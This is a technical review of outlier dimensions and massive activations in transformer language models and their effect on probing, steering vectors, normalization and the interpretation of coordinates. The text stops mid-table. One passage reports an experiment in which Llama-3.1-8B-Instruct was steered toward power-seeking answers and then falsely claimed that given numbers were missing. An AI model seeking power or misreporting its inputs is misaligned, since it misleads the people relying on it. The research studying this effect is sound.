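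Centering can even make unrelated tokens look more similar when spikes from massive activations shift the mean. For ordinary tokens of length 32, the offset of −20 calculated earlier would give two unrelated tokens a cosine similarity of nearly 0.3. Removing the spikes before computing the mean avoids this.

### What outlier dimensions encode

Token position is the clearest example of information in outlier dimensions. Luo and colleagues found that one coordinate held the smallest entry in 96.6% of BERT-base activation vectors, and traced this to the learned vector that marks the first position. A linear probe could recover a token's position almost perfectly from the lowest three layers, and the outlier coordinates ranked highly by |w_j·x_j|. That ranking is only weak evidence that the outliers encode position, because the probe had no bias term and could have used a nearly constant outlier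 as one, for example to favor early positions, which every sentence has.

Luo and colleagues also trained RoBERTa with and without position vectors, and the outliers appeared only in the model with position vectors. This is a more direct test, but the model without position vectors had a perplexity of 354, compared with 4.3 for the other model. It had learned so little that other differences between the models could explain the missing outliers.

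Evidence from other models also links outliers to position. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the outlier coordinates respond strongly to the first token, to periods, or to both. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average similarity between two first tokens is above 0.99, compared with about 0.6 for tokens elsewhere. Delisle and Tan found that in eight models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the PC1 coefficient explains 17–26% of the variation in the logarithm of a token's position. Removing PC1 reduces the share of this variation that the activation explains from 99% to 83% in GPT-2, but hardly at all in Pythia-6.9B.

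Puccetti and colleagues found that outlier values in BERT and RoBERTa also correlate with how often the current token occurs in the training data. In BERT, this correlation peaks in the early layers for coordinate 308 and in the middle layers for coordinate 381. It persists without the special tokens at the start and end of a text. The correlation does not establish that frequency causes the outliers, despite the paper's title, and the experiments with other optimizers point to a different cause for their concentration on single coordinates.

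A linear fit can miss such a relationship. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a rank correlation of about 0.55 between token frequency and the size of the PC1 coefficient at positions after the first, but a linear regression on the same coefficient explained only 0.2% of the variation in log frequency. This is probably because a few massive activations dominate the regression, while using ranks limits their influence.

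In the last layer, outliers are related to the frequency of the next token instead of the current one. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the activation and that token's output weights. Macocco and colleagues found that the output weights of outlier coordinates tend to correlate with token frequency. In Pythia-12B, 36 such coordinates add about as much to the scores of the words they make more likely as the other 5,084 do. When the researchers kept only these 36, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the" and "a", and was right 4.7% of the time. With 36 random coordinates instead, its accuracy was below 0.1%.

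Removing the outliers had opposite effects in the two studies. Pythia-12B predicted more distinct tokens without them (11,116 instead of 7,504), while Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT predicted common words more often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the studies used different models and different rules for selecting outliers. Another possible reason is that disabling outliers in every layer damages BERT so badly that it defaults to common words.

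Outliers can also encode the label a probe is meant to predict, at least after fine-tuning. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five binary classification tasks, such as whether a film review is positive. They then classified each sentence by comparing the single highest-variance coordinate with a threshold.

| Model | Average accuracy, full model | Average accuracy, one coordinate |
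|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

In GPT-2, a single coordinate performs nearly as well as all of them together. BERT's highest-variance coordinate does worse, but some of its other coordinates can do much better. On a task that involves judging whether a sentence answers a question, using only BERT's largest outlier reduces performance by more than 22%, while using only its fifth-largest reduces it by 0.6%.

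These results do not show that the outlier dimensions encoded the labels before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains the model to make the label easy to read, and writing it to a large coordinate is an efficient way to do that because even a small weight on that coordinate has a strong effect. In GPT-2, the three largest outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems to have added task information to existing outliers.

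The result is different in models without this extra training. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Probes given only the length of each activation performed close to chance, while probes on activations rescaled to length one did essentially as well as probes on the original activations. The length therefore adds little, but rescaling keeps every coordinate, so the outliers could still contain useful information.

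Removing PC1 is a better test because that direction contains most of the outlier variance in many models. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four text classification tasks, using activations averaged over the first 64 tokens. Average accuracy with the full activation was 79–86%, and removing PC1 changed it by less than 0.2 points in all eight models. With PC1 alone, accuracy was 38–40%, slightly above the 35% expected from guessing if the classes were equally common.

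The small excess over chance could come from text length. If the first token has a spike of height M and the other tokens don't, averaging n tokens gives M/n, so the average depends on the number of tokens. A probe could use this if, for example, negative reviews tended to be longer.

### Telling a concept from its correlates

A probe can be accurate because it detects the concept or because it detects something that usually occurs with it, such as position or punctuation. Outlier dimensions make the second case more likely, since they carry such information and L2 penalties favor them. Suppose 90% of tokens with a concept appear late in the text and 90% of tokens without it appear early. One large coordinate depends only on position, and a smaller one detects the concept with 80% accuracy at every position. A probe that used only the large coordinate would be 90% accurate on this text without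 detecting the concept.

| Test tokens | Accuracy from the position coordinate | Accuracy from the concept coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present, late | 100% | 80% |
| Concept present, early | 0% | 80% |
| Concept absent, late | 0% | 80% |
| Concept absent, early | 100% | 80% |
| All, in their usual proportions | 90% | 80% |
| All, with the four groups equally large | 50% | 80% |

The position coordinate looks better on ordinary test data, but making the four groups equally large shows that it carries no information about the concept. Analysts should balance the training data in the same way if they want the probe itself to ignore position.

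When there are too few examples to balance the groups, analysts can instead shuffle the concept labels among tokens at similar positions. This preserves the link between concept and position but destroys any other link. They then train a new probe on the shuffled labels. In the example, this probe would reach 90%, so a probe trained on the real labels would need to exceed 90% to show that it had found anything besides position. The same control works for punctuation, token frequency or text length, but only if the analyst has thought to check for them.

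A more common control tests for memorization. Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. Selectivity is the real probe's accuracy minus the second probe's, so it is low when a probe can simply memorize words. For grammatical forms such as plural or past tense, selectivity was 0.4–0.6, so memorization does not explain the result. However, random labels have no systematic link to position, so a probe that relies on position would still look selective.

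Their results also show that a probe can succeed despite extreme outliers. Linear probes for grammatical forms remained highly accurate even in models whose middle layers have values in the thousands, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Luo and colleagues also found that outliers had little effect on classifiers. When they set BERT's and RoBERTa's outliers to zero and retrained the classifiers, accuracy on three sentiment tasks changed by at most 0.5 points. Zeroing the outliers helped cosine similarity more. On one benchmark, its correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity rose from 0.59 to 0.63 in BERT and from 0.57 to 0.61 in RoBERTa.

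### Sparse probing with and without PC1

Sparse probing results also change little when the autoencoder is trained without PC1. Delisle and Tan compared features from standard dictionaries and from PC1 bypass in eight models. For each task, they chose the 20 features whose activity was most informative about the class, standardized them and fitted a logistic classifier. The four tasks covered the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topic of news stories and the emotion in short messages.

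Averaged over the tasks, the difference ranged from −0.3 points in GPT-2 to +0.95 in Pythia-1.4B. On single tasks it ranged from −2.4 to +3.1 points, with no consistent direction. Adding the PC1 coefficient to the 20 bypass features also made almost no difference. Twenty random features reached only 46–49%, compared with 74–81% for the selected ones, so the test can distinguish useful features from useless ones.

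Although tiles fill the top of importance rankings, they do little harm here, probably because of how the features are selected. A tile carries little information about a text's topic or sentiment, so this procedure is unlikely to select it. Standardization also keeps features with large scores from gaining an advantage under the classifier's penalty.

The result varies more under other settings. With a single feature, bypass reduced average accuracy by 2.6 points in GPT-2 and raised it by 1.8 in Qwen-2.5-7B. When the probes used only a text's final token, bypass raised accuracy from 55.9% to 61.8% in Pythia-160M, but accuracy changed by less than a point in most other models.

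Whitening improved sparse probing by about 7% in Saraswatula and Klindt's experiments on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In the same two models, bypass improved 20-feature probes by only 0.5 and 0.3 points. The tests used different tasks and dictionaries, but the difference suggests that most of whitening's benefit for probing does not come from reducing PC1.

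## Steering vectors that mostly move outliers

A difference-in-means vector often has its largest entries in outlier dimensions, because the two averages tend to differ most there in absolute size. Such a vector classifies poorly as a probe, and steering with it makes a large change to a coordinate that may have little to do with the intended behavior. Normalization then spreads the change to all the other coordinates.

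### Share of length and share of effect

Let O be the set of outlier coordinates, which researchers should choose from ordinary activations before they look at the steering vector v. The outlier share is the fraction of the vector's squared length that lies on these coordinates:

s = Σ_{j∈O} v_j² / ‖v‖².

If 2 of 4,096 coordinates are outliers, vectors in random directions have an average outlier share of 0.05%. When the outlier is a direction such as PC1, the outlier share is the squared cosine similarity between v and PC1.

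Outliers can make up most of a steering vector's squared length but cause only a small part of the change in behavior. Suppose the outlier part of a sentiment vector has length 10 and the remainder has length 5, so the outlier share of the squared length is s = 100/125 = 80%. If the model's score for a positive next word rises by 0.01 per unit along the outlier part and by 0.2 per unit along the remainder, the two parts add 0.1 and 1.0, so the outliers cause about 9% of the total effect. Adding the effects this way works only for small steps. With larger steps, the two parts interact through normalization, and their separate effects may not add up to the effect of the whole vector.

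When vectors are rescaled to length one, a larger outlier share also makes the same steering strength push less along the remainder. A vector with s = 96% has a remainder of length 0.2, so researchers need five times the strength to push as hard along it as a vector without outliers does. This makes the outlier part five times as large too.

### How outliers get into the vector

The simplest steering vector is the average activation on texts with some property, such as fantasy stories. This average includes the whole mean offset. Suppose the offset has length 100 and each of two topics adds a component of length 5, perpendicular to the offset and to the other topic's component. The topic component makes up 0.25% of each average's squared length, and the two averages have a cosine similarity of 0.998, so steering toward either topic adds almost the same vector.

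A difference in means cancels any offset that both sets of texts share, but it doesn't fully cancel an outlier that varies from text to text. With n independent examples in each set, a coordinate with standard deviation σ leaves a random difference of about σ√(2/n). For example, a model might have one outlier with a standard deviation of 100, 4,095 ordinary coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and a true topic difference of length 5 that lies entirely in the ordinary coordinates. With 50 examples per set, the outlier's random difference is about 20, which is about 68% of the steering vector's squared length. With 5,000 examples per set, the random difference is about 2 and the share falls to 13%.

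Pairs of prompts that differ in a single word need fewer examples, because most of the variation is the same in both prompts and cancels. But if the prompts in a pair differ systematically in position or length, more examples don't help. Suppose researchers average over all tokens of a text, and the first token has a spike of 2,600 on one coordinate, as in LLaMA2-7B. That coordinate then averages 52 in texts of 50 tokens and 26 in texts of 100 tokens. The difference of 26 is nearly the length of an entire ordinary activation in that model, about 32. If the topic difference has length 5, the outlier coordinate accounts for 96% of the steering vector's squared length.

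Taking activations only at the last token avoids this dilution, but the vector then depends on which token comes last. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or line break can also have massive activations. If a tenth of the positive prompts ended on such a token and none of the negative ones did, the vector's outlier coordinate would be about 260.

The first token's activations cancel exactly if all prompts begin with the same marker. Early steering experiments on GPT-2-XL subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", with an end-of-text marker in front of each word. The marker can attend only to itself, so its activations are identical in both prompts and their difference is zero. A vector from a single prompt keeps the marker's activations, and adding it at five times its size would make any massive activation at the first position six times as large. The researchers found that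 subtracting a second prompt preserved the model's abilities better, even if that prompt was a blank space.

Agreement between training examples can be a misleading sign of quality for the same reason. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. It found that steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions. But if every positive prompt is longer than its partner, the outlier entry can have the same sign in every pair and produce high agreement even when the differences contain nothing useful for steering.

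Braun also compared steering vectors made from seven types of training prompt. The vectors had clearly different directions but steered about equally well, which suggests that much of each vector's length has little influence on the behavior. Outliers may account for some of that length, although changing a prompt's wording affects many other coordinates too.

### Subtracting the average activation

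Mean-centering a steering vector removes the shared offset when there is no natural opposite to subtract. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation on the target texts as

x_i = α_i·f + b + n_i,

where f is the direction for the property, b is the offset that all activations share, and n_i is everything else about that token. If the n_i are independent and average to zero, the mean over many tokens approaches ᾱf + b, where ᾱ is the average of the α_i. The mean over a sample of general training text approximates b, so subtracting it leaves ᾱf.

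Jorgensen and colleagues built vectors from fantasy, science fiction and sports stories at layer 29 of GPT-2-XL and ranked the vocabulary by dot product with each one. Without centering, all three genres had the same top five tokens ("unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful"), as one would expect from vectors with a cosine similarity near 1. After centering, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

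In the toxicity experiment, GPT-2 Small continued the first halves of toxic online comments. One steering vector was the average activation on a set of "loving" texts, tested with and without centering. Separate classifiers scored the continuations for positive sentiment and toxicity. The centered vector gave the most positive sentiment and the lowest toxicity of all the methods, including "Love" minus "Hate". The researchers searched for the settings that minimized toxicity for each method, so a badly chosen strength is unlikely to explain why the uncentered vector did worse. A centered vector from non-toxic comments also reduced toxicity but raised sentiment much less, so the choice of target texts still matters after centering.

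In the genre experiment, Jorgensen and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the first half of a story and steered the continuation toward another genre. They then counted word stems that occurred in only one genre's stories. Centered steering made the target genre's words more frequent and the original genre's words less frequent. This shows that the centered vectors work, but the comparison was with unsteered text, so it doesn't measure how much centering contributed.

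A third experiment does measure the gain from centering, using function vectors, which are meant to make a model do a task such as naming a country's capital without any examples in the prompt. At layer 15 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, centering raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French, while four simpler word tasks improved only slightly.

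Centering didn't help at every layer, and the strength of the offset at a layer did not seem to predict whether it would. This counts against the simplest explanation, that centering helps only because the offset takes up part of the steering vector's length. The harm from an offset also depends on how later layers respond to it. Centering removes an offset equally well whether it lies on one coordinate or a thousand, so these experiments are evidence about the size of outliers but not about their alignment with the axes.

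### What normalization does with a larger outlier

A steering vector that changes only one outlier can still shrink every other coordinate after RMSNorm. Take an activation with 4,096 coordinates, one at 1,000 and the rest at 1 or −1. Its length is √(1,000² + 4,095) ≈ 1,002. RMSNorm multiplies every coordinate by 64/1,002, so the outlier becomes 63.9 and the others become 0.064 in magnitude. If a steering vector adds 500 to the outlier and nothing elsewhere, the length rises to about 1,501 and the other coordinates shrink to 0.043 after RMSNorm.

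| Outlier in the stream | Outlier after RMSNorm | Other entries after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 500 | 63.5 | 0.127 |
| 1,000 | 63.9 | 0.064 |
| 1,500 | 63.9 | 0.043 |
| 2,000 | 64.0 | 0.032 |

Increasing the outlier from 1,000 to 1,500 changes its normalized value by only 0.1%, since that value is already close to its maximum of 64. But every other coordinate in the next block's input shrinks by a third. A learned gain close to zero on the outlier coordinate doesn't prevent this shrinkage, because the gain acts after the division by the vector's length.

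The effect also depends strongly on the sign. Subtracting 500 doubles the other entries, and subtracting 1,000 makes them about 16 times as large. If a vector improves sentiment at positive strength but produces nonsense at negative strength, its outlier component may be the cause, although many other nonlinear steps could produce the same asymmetry.

When the final normalization shrinks the ordinary coordinates, the model's next-word predictions become less certain. If two words' scores differ by 3, and the difference comes entirely from ordinary coordinates, the first word is about 20 times as likely as the second. Shrinking those coordinates by a third reduces the difference to 2, which makes the first word only about 7 times as likely. Samples become more varied, which a researcher could mistake for a change in style.

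Normalization can also limit what an uncentered vector achieves at any strength. Let the activation be b + r, where the offset b has length 100 and the rest r has length 30. The property f has length 5, and all three are perpendicular. Steering with the uncentered average gives

b + r + α(b + f) = (1 + α)b + r + αf.

At α = 10, the offset has length 1,100. After RMSNorm, the added property has length 2.9, and the token's own content r has shrunk from 18.4 to 1.7. Raising α further can't bring the property's length above 3.2, because the offset grows too. With the centered vector at the same α, the property has length about 28 and r keeps 90% of its normalized length. No choice of α makes up for this difference, which may be why the uncentered vector did worse in the toxicity experiment even after tuning.

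These examples apply only when the outlier holds most of the activation's squared length. If the outlier is 30 and the other 4,095 entries are 1 or −1, raising it by half shrinks the others by about 10% after normalization. The largest values Li and Subramani report for Llama-3-8B at ordinary words are about this size, so steering those words along an outlier should do less damage than the same relative change in Qwen's middle layers.

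### Disturbed attention

A steering vector with a large outlier part could also make ordinary tokens look like attention sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, a sink has values of about 2,600 and −1,500 on two coordinates, which RMSNorm turns into 55 and −32. Suppose steering adds 260 and −150, a tenth of the sink's raw values, to an ordinary token whose vector has length 32. The new length is about 302, and RMSNorm again gives 55 and −32 on those coordinates. The token's other normalized entries shrink from around 1 to about 0.1.

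An attention head would then compute nearly the same key for this token as for the real sink. Later tokens would split their attention between the two and could get little information from the steered token. The risk is largest when researchers steer every token of the prompt. Steering only the final token, as Jorgensen and colleagues do, doesn't change the keys of earlier tokens, but it still changes the final token's queries, which determine which tokens it attends to.

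Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, examine this last step by steering the queries directly. Adding λr to a query changes its score for token j by λ(r·k_j)/√d′, where k_j is that token's key and d′ is the number of entries in a key. If every score changes by the same amount, the attention weights stay the same. Only differences between keys matter:

λ·r·(k_j − k_m)/√d′ for two tokens j and m.

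A sink's key is nearly the same in every text and differs from ordinary keys. If r has a component along that difference, it should raise or lower attention to the sink in every text.

For each attention head, Luo and colleagues (2026) define the focus set as the smallest set of tokens that together receive 80% of the attention. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward power-seeking answers while it worked on unrelated tasks. In 31% of all pairings of a head with a generated token, at least 10% of the attention moved from the focus set to other tokens. On math problems, the steered model sometimes claimed that a number plainly given in the prompt was missing. In a separate run on 100 problems, it did this in 11% of its answers, while the unsteered model never did.

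As a remedy, they find the main directions in which the keys of focus tokens differ from those of other tokens, and remove these directions from r. They apply this to the 20% of heads where steering disturbs attention most. To learn what each part of the vector does, they also steer those heads with the retained part alone and the removed part alone, leaving the other heads unsteered. "Attention lost" is the share of cases in which at least 10% of the attention left the focus set.

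| Vector added to the selected heads | Truthfulness score | Accuracy on unrelated tasks | Attention lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Retained part | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Removed part | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, scaled to the retained part's length | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The retained part produces 88% of the gain in truthfulness and 21% of the loss in accuracy. The removed part produces little gain and much of the loss, though it is shorter. So the steering and the damage can come from largely separate parts of a vector, and a part's length is a poor predictor of either effect. However, the last row shows that the removed part also steers fairly well once it is long enough.

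The link to outliers is indirect. Focus sets probably contain the sink in many heads, because sinks draw so much attention, but the measurements don't separate attention lost by sinks from attention lost by informative tokens. The wrong answers about missing numbers suggest that informative tokens lose some. Steering the residual stream is also harder to analyze, because it changes queries, keys, values and MLP inputs at once. In the same study, adding a difference-in-means vector to the residual stream raised the truthfulness score from 46.1 to 76.8 but lowered accuracy on grade-school math from 75% to 14%. How much of that loss comes from outliers, if any, is unknown.

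### Steering with part of a vector

One test on GPT-2-XL suggests that a topic vector can work without depending on just a few coordinates. Researchers subtracted the activations for a blank space from those for "wedding", then steered the model with only the first n of the resulting vector's 1,600 coordinates. As n increased, the number of wedding-related words in the model's continuations rose fairly smoothly. For one prompt, the first 1,120 coordinates produced more of these words than all 1,600.

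If a single outlier had caused the effect, the number of wedding words should have jumped when that coordinate was added. The smooth rise fits a direction spread over many coordinates. If a vector's length is spread evenly, keeping 70% of its coordinates gives a cosine similarity of √0.7 ≈ 0.84 with the original. The better result with 1,120 coordinates than with all 1,600 could mean that the last 480 include an outlier that weakens the rest through normalization, but it could equally be a quirk of that prompt. Adding coordinates in numerical order is also a poor way to test for outliers. Adding only the outlier coordinates, and then only the others, would test their effect directly.

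Delisle and Tan's grammar test, in which edits try to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are", approaches the problem through autoencoder features. Delisle and Tan built 32,000 prompts from ten sentence templates, with 40 subject nouns and 20 distracting nouns in singular and plural. For a prompt with activation h and a donor prompt whose subject has the other number, the edit is

h′ = h + λ Σ_{j∈J} [z_j(h_donor) − z_j(h)]·d_j,

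where J contains up to five features, z_j is a feature's score and d_j is its direction. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the edit depends on the prompt. It also leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place, so only the chosen features change. At λ = 1 it copies the donor's scores, and at λ = 2 it doubles the change.

| Model | Features chosen from | Success, λ = 0.5 | Success, λ = 1 | Success, λ = 2 |
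|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ordinary top 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 | top 50 without PC1-aligned features | 0% | 9.0% | 49.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | ordinary top 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | top 50 without PC1-aligned features | 0% | 31.9% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | ordinary top 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | top 50 without PC1-aligned features | 0.1% | 4.2% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ordinary top 50 | 0.3% | 64.8% | 78.8% |
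| Gemma-2-2B | top 50 without PC1-aligned features | 0.3% | 64.8% | 78.7% |

Random features never succeeded, in any model or at any strength. The ordinary ranking did hardly better in the three affected models, with a success rate of at most 0.5%. In Gemma-2-2B, where few top features are tiles, excluding PC1-aligned features made almost no difference. This supports the view that PC1 had pushed the useful features out of the top 50. In GPT-2, using a single feature worked almost as well as using five, with success rates of 8.7% and 9.0%, but results ranged from 3.3% to 17.6% over three training runs.

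Damage from moving an outlier probably had little to do with the ordinary ranking's failure. Two prompts that differ only in a later noun have identical activations up to that noun, including any massive activation at the first token. Tiles active before the noun therefore have the same scores in both prompts, so copying those scores changes nothing, which would explain why doubling the strength hardly helped. The test is good evidence that PC1 distorts the choice of features to edit, but weak evidence about fixed vectors with a large outlier share.

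Removing PC1-aligned features doesn't guarantee success either. In Pythia-160M, every condition stayed at 0%, even at double strength, although the features chosen after this removal had close counterparts in other training runs. Delisle and Tan edited only the final token in this model but all tokens in the others, which may have contributed to the failure.

### Checks for a steering study

The claim that outliers dominate steering vectors in current models rests on mechanistic reasoning and indirect evidence. Qwen-2.5-7B probably has this problem, because its activations vary enormously along PC1 even at tokens after the first. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors taken from later tokens should have a smaller outlier share if the tokenizer adds the start-of-text marker. A study can test both predictions by reporting each vector's outlier share, along with the layer, the token positions and the rule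 for choosing O.

How much the vector disturbs normalization depends on the activations it is added to and on the strength α, as well as on the share. Researchers should also report the average length of the activations before and after steering.

To measure how much of a steering vector's effect comes from the outlier dimensions, researchers can split the vector v into its outlier part v_O and the remainder v_R, which is zero on the outlier coordinates, and steer with each separately. Steering with the parts at their original lengths shows what each contributes to the actual intervention. Repeating the test with both parts scaled to the same length, as Luo and colleagues (2026) did for their two components, checks whether a part had a weak effect only because it was short.

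| Outlier part alone | Remainder alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| no effect | full effect | the outliers only add length and possibly side effects |
| full effect | no effect | the vector works through overall scale, position or a concept stored on the outlier |
| some effect | some effect | both parts matter |
| no effect | no effect | the whole vector works only because the two parts interact |

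In the second case, researchers should check whether the positive and negative prompts differ in length, first token or last token. If balancing the prompts removes the effect, the vector encoded the layout of the prompts.

Researchers usually compare a steering vector with a random vector of the same length to check whether any large change to the residual stream would alter the output. But a random vector has almost no outlier part, so it would look harmless next to a steering vector with an outlier share of 80%, even if all the damage from the steering vector came from normalization.

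A better control also matches the covariance Σ of the activations. Researchers draw a vector from a normal distribution with covariance Σ and rescale it to the length of v, so it tends to be large in the same directions as the activations. If PC1 holds 97% of the variance, a typical draw has about 94% of its squared length along PC1, so the control mostly steers along the outlier, with a random sign. If the control changes sentiment as much as the sentiment vector does, the sentiment vector has no specific effect.

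Shuffling the labels gives nearly the same control without an estimate of Σ. Researchers randomly split the training examples into two groups, subtract one group's average from the other's and rescale the result. If they shuffle labels only among prompts that match in length and in their first and last tokens, as in the probe control, the control vector also contains the positional difference. A real topic vector should steer better than this control vector.

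Researchers should also compare v and v_R at the same steering effect instead of the same α. v_R is shorter, so at the same α it changes the activation less and could look safer for that reason alone. Suppose α is instead chosen separately for each vector, so that both raise the frequency of fantasy words by the same amount. If perplexity on unrelated text is then lower with v_R, removing the outliers has improved the vector.

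## Whether outliers justify reading coordinates one by one

Researchers often study MLP neurons individually by collecting the texts that activate each neuron most strongly. Outlier dimensions seem to justify doing the same with the residual stream, because they show that training favors some coordinates over other directions. The argument has three steps:

1. Outliers lie on single coordinates, so the coordinates form a privileged basis.
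2. In a privileged basis, each axis tends to carry a single meaning.
3. Researchers can therefore interpret residual-stream coordinates one at a time, as they do neurons.

This argument conflates three properties that a direction can have separately. A direction is statistically special if activations are distributed differently along it than along random directions, for example with a larger mean or heavier tails. It is functionally important if changing the activation along it affects the model's predictions more than an equally large change along other directions does. It is interpretable if a short description predicts where the activation along it will be high or low on new text.

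One coordinate dominates cosine similarity in GPT-2's last layer, but Timkey and van Schijndel found that the model's predictions hardly depend on it there. In a rotated LLaMA2-7B, the large vector at the first token is still important but no longer stands out on any coordinate. Autoencoder features can be interpretable without aligning with a single coordinate.

### One large coordinate is enough to pass the test

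The first step of the argument is correct if "privileged" means statistically special, which is how Elhage and colleagues define it. But "basis" refers to all d axes, and a single axis can make a model pass their test. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries, one equal to 30 and the rest drawn from a standard normal distribution. The kurtosis of its entries is about 135, far above the 3 expected without special axes. Without the one large entry, it is about 3. A high kurtosis therefore shows that at least one coordinate is unusual, but does not show whether the other 4,095 are.

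The comparison with neurons is also weak. The neuron axes are special because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, whereas the outliers' alignment with residual-stream coordinates seems to come mainly from training with Adam.

### Privileged axes without single meanings

MLP neurons are a good test of the second step, because their axes are privileged by design. Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* trains a 16,384-feature autoencoder on the 2,048 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. For each feature, Nanda calculated how much of the decoder direction's squared length lay on its largest neuron and on the next nine. He excluded features that were almost never active. About 4% of the rest lay mainly on one neuron, and another 4% mainly on roughly two to ten. The other 92% were spread more widely, with less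 than 35% of their squared length on their ten largest neurons.

Yet almost all features had decoder weights with a much higher kurtosis than random vectors. These two results are compatible. If one of 2,048 neurons holds 10% of a feature's squared length and the rest is spread at random, the kurtosis of the weights is about 23. The neuron axes are clearly special in this case, but reading only the top neuron would miss 90% of the feature's squared length.

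Nanda's results come from one small model, and he could not rule out that noise made the features look more spread out than they are. He also found a bug in how the code normalized the decoder. Still, six of the first eight features he looked at seemed interpretable, including some spread over many neurons.

Results are similar in a larger model. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random autoencoder features with 100 random MLP neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found the features significantly more interpretable. In a manual inspection of 50 of each, the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. If neurons often lack a single meaning even though each has its own nonlinear function, outliers are a poor reason to expect each residual-stream coordinate to have one.

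### How coordinates score

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tested residual-stream coordinates directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, using Pythia-70M, which has 512 coordinates. At each layer, they scored 150 directions of each of five kinds: coordinates, random directions, principal components, directions from independent component analysis (ICA, which looks for directions with strongly non-normal activations) and features of a ReLU autoencoder.

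As in Delisle and Tan's test of tiles, one language model described each direction and another predicted its activations from the description. GPT-4 wrote the description from five highly active text fragments, and GPT-3.5 predicted activations on ten others, five highly active and five random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For coordinates and random directions, the researchers first set negative activations to zero.

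Cunningham and colleagues found the coordinates no more interpretable than random directions. Autoencoder features scored far higher than all alternatives in the early layers, but the gap narrowed with depth. Their scores were comparable to ICA's at layer 4, and they had almost no advantage in the final layer. When only random fragments were used for scoring, all scores fell, but the autoencoder features stayed ahead, especially in early layers.

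Across the autoencoder features, the correlation between a feature's variance and its interpretability score was also only 0.02. This counts against the idea that a coordinate with large values is more likely to have a clear meaning.

Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict the "s" that follows an apostrophe in words such as "let's". Coordinate 21 represented apostrophes better than any other single coordinate. Many of its most extreme values occurred on apostrophes, but its moderate values occurred on all sorts of tokens. It was only the tenth-largest input to the apostrophe feature, and the nine larger inputs did not have apostrophes among their top examples. A researcher who looked only at extreme values would have labeled coordinate 21 an apostrophe detector and overlooked most of what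 the model uses to represent apostrophes.

The test is good evidence against most coordinates having a single meaning, but an average over 150 coordinates can't rule out a few exceptions. Suppose 5% of coordinates scored 0.5 higher than random directions and the rest scored the same. The average would rise by only 0.025. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.04, too wide to detect that difference.

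Massive activations could also have made the random directions look too good. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's long vector typically has a component of about ±47 along a random direction, compared with about ±0.5 for an ordinary token's vector. About half of random directions would therefore have the first token as their top example, and "active at the start of the text" would describe them very well. An ordinary coordinate doesn't include the outliers, so it wouldn't benefit from this effect. Pythia-70M also has outlier dimensions, and if they are largest at the start of a fragment, they could have hidden a small advantage of ordinary coordinates over random directions.

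There is little newer evidence on coordinates. Simon and colleagues compared raw neurons with autoencoder features in the protein model ESM3, scoring each direction by how similar its most strongly activating inputs are. The raw neurons, presumably the coordinates of the autoencoders' input vector, scored near zero. The study did not compare them with random directions, so it shows that coordinates are poor units of meaning but not whether they are better than arbitrary directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that, in a vision model, directions found by an autoencoder are more interpretable than single neurons, and those found by a simple clustering method are more interpretable still.

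Automated interpretability scores don't distinguish trained transformers from random ones, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that a direction reflects something the model has learned.

### The interpretability illusion

People who look through top examples by hand face a similar problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT-base, where the 768-entry vector of a special token at the start of each sentence serves as a summary of the sentence. They call the entries neurons, but these entries are coordinates of the residual stream.

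Coordinate 221 looked easy to interpret within any one dataset, but the sentences with the highest values followed unrelated patterns in different datasets. Among questions from Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking objects out of bags and pockets.

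To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed vectors for about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the set contained top examples or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
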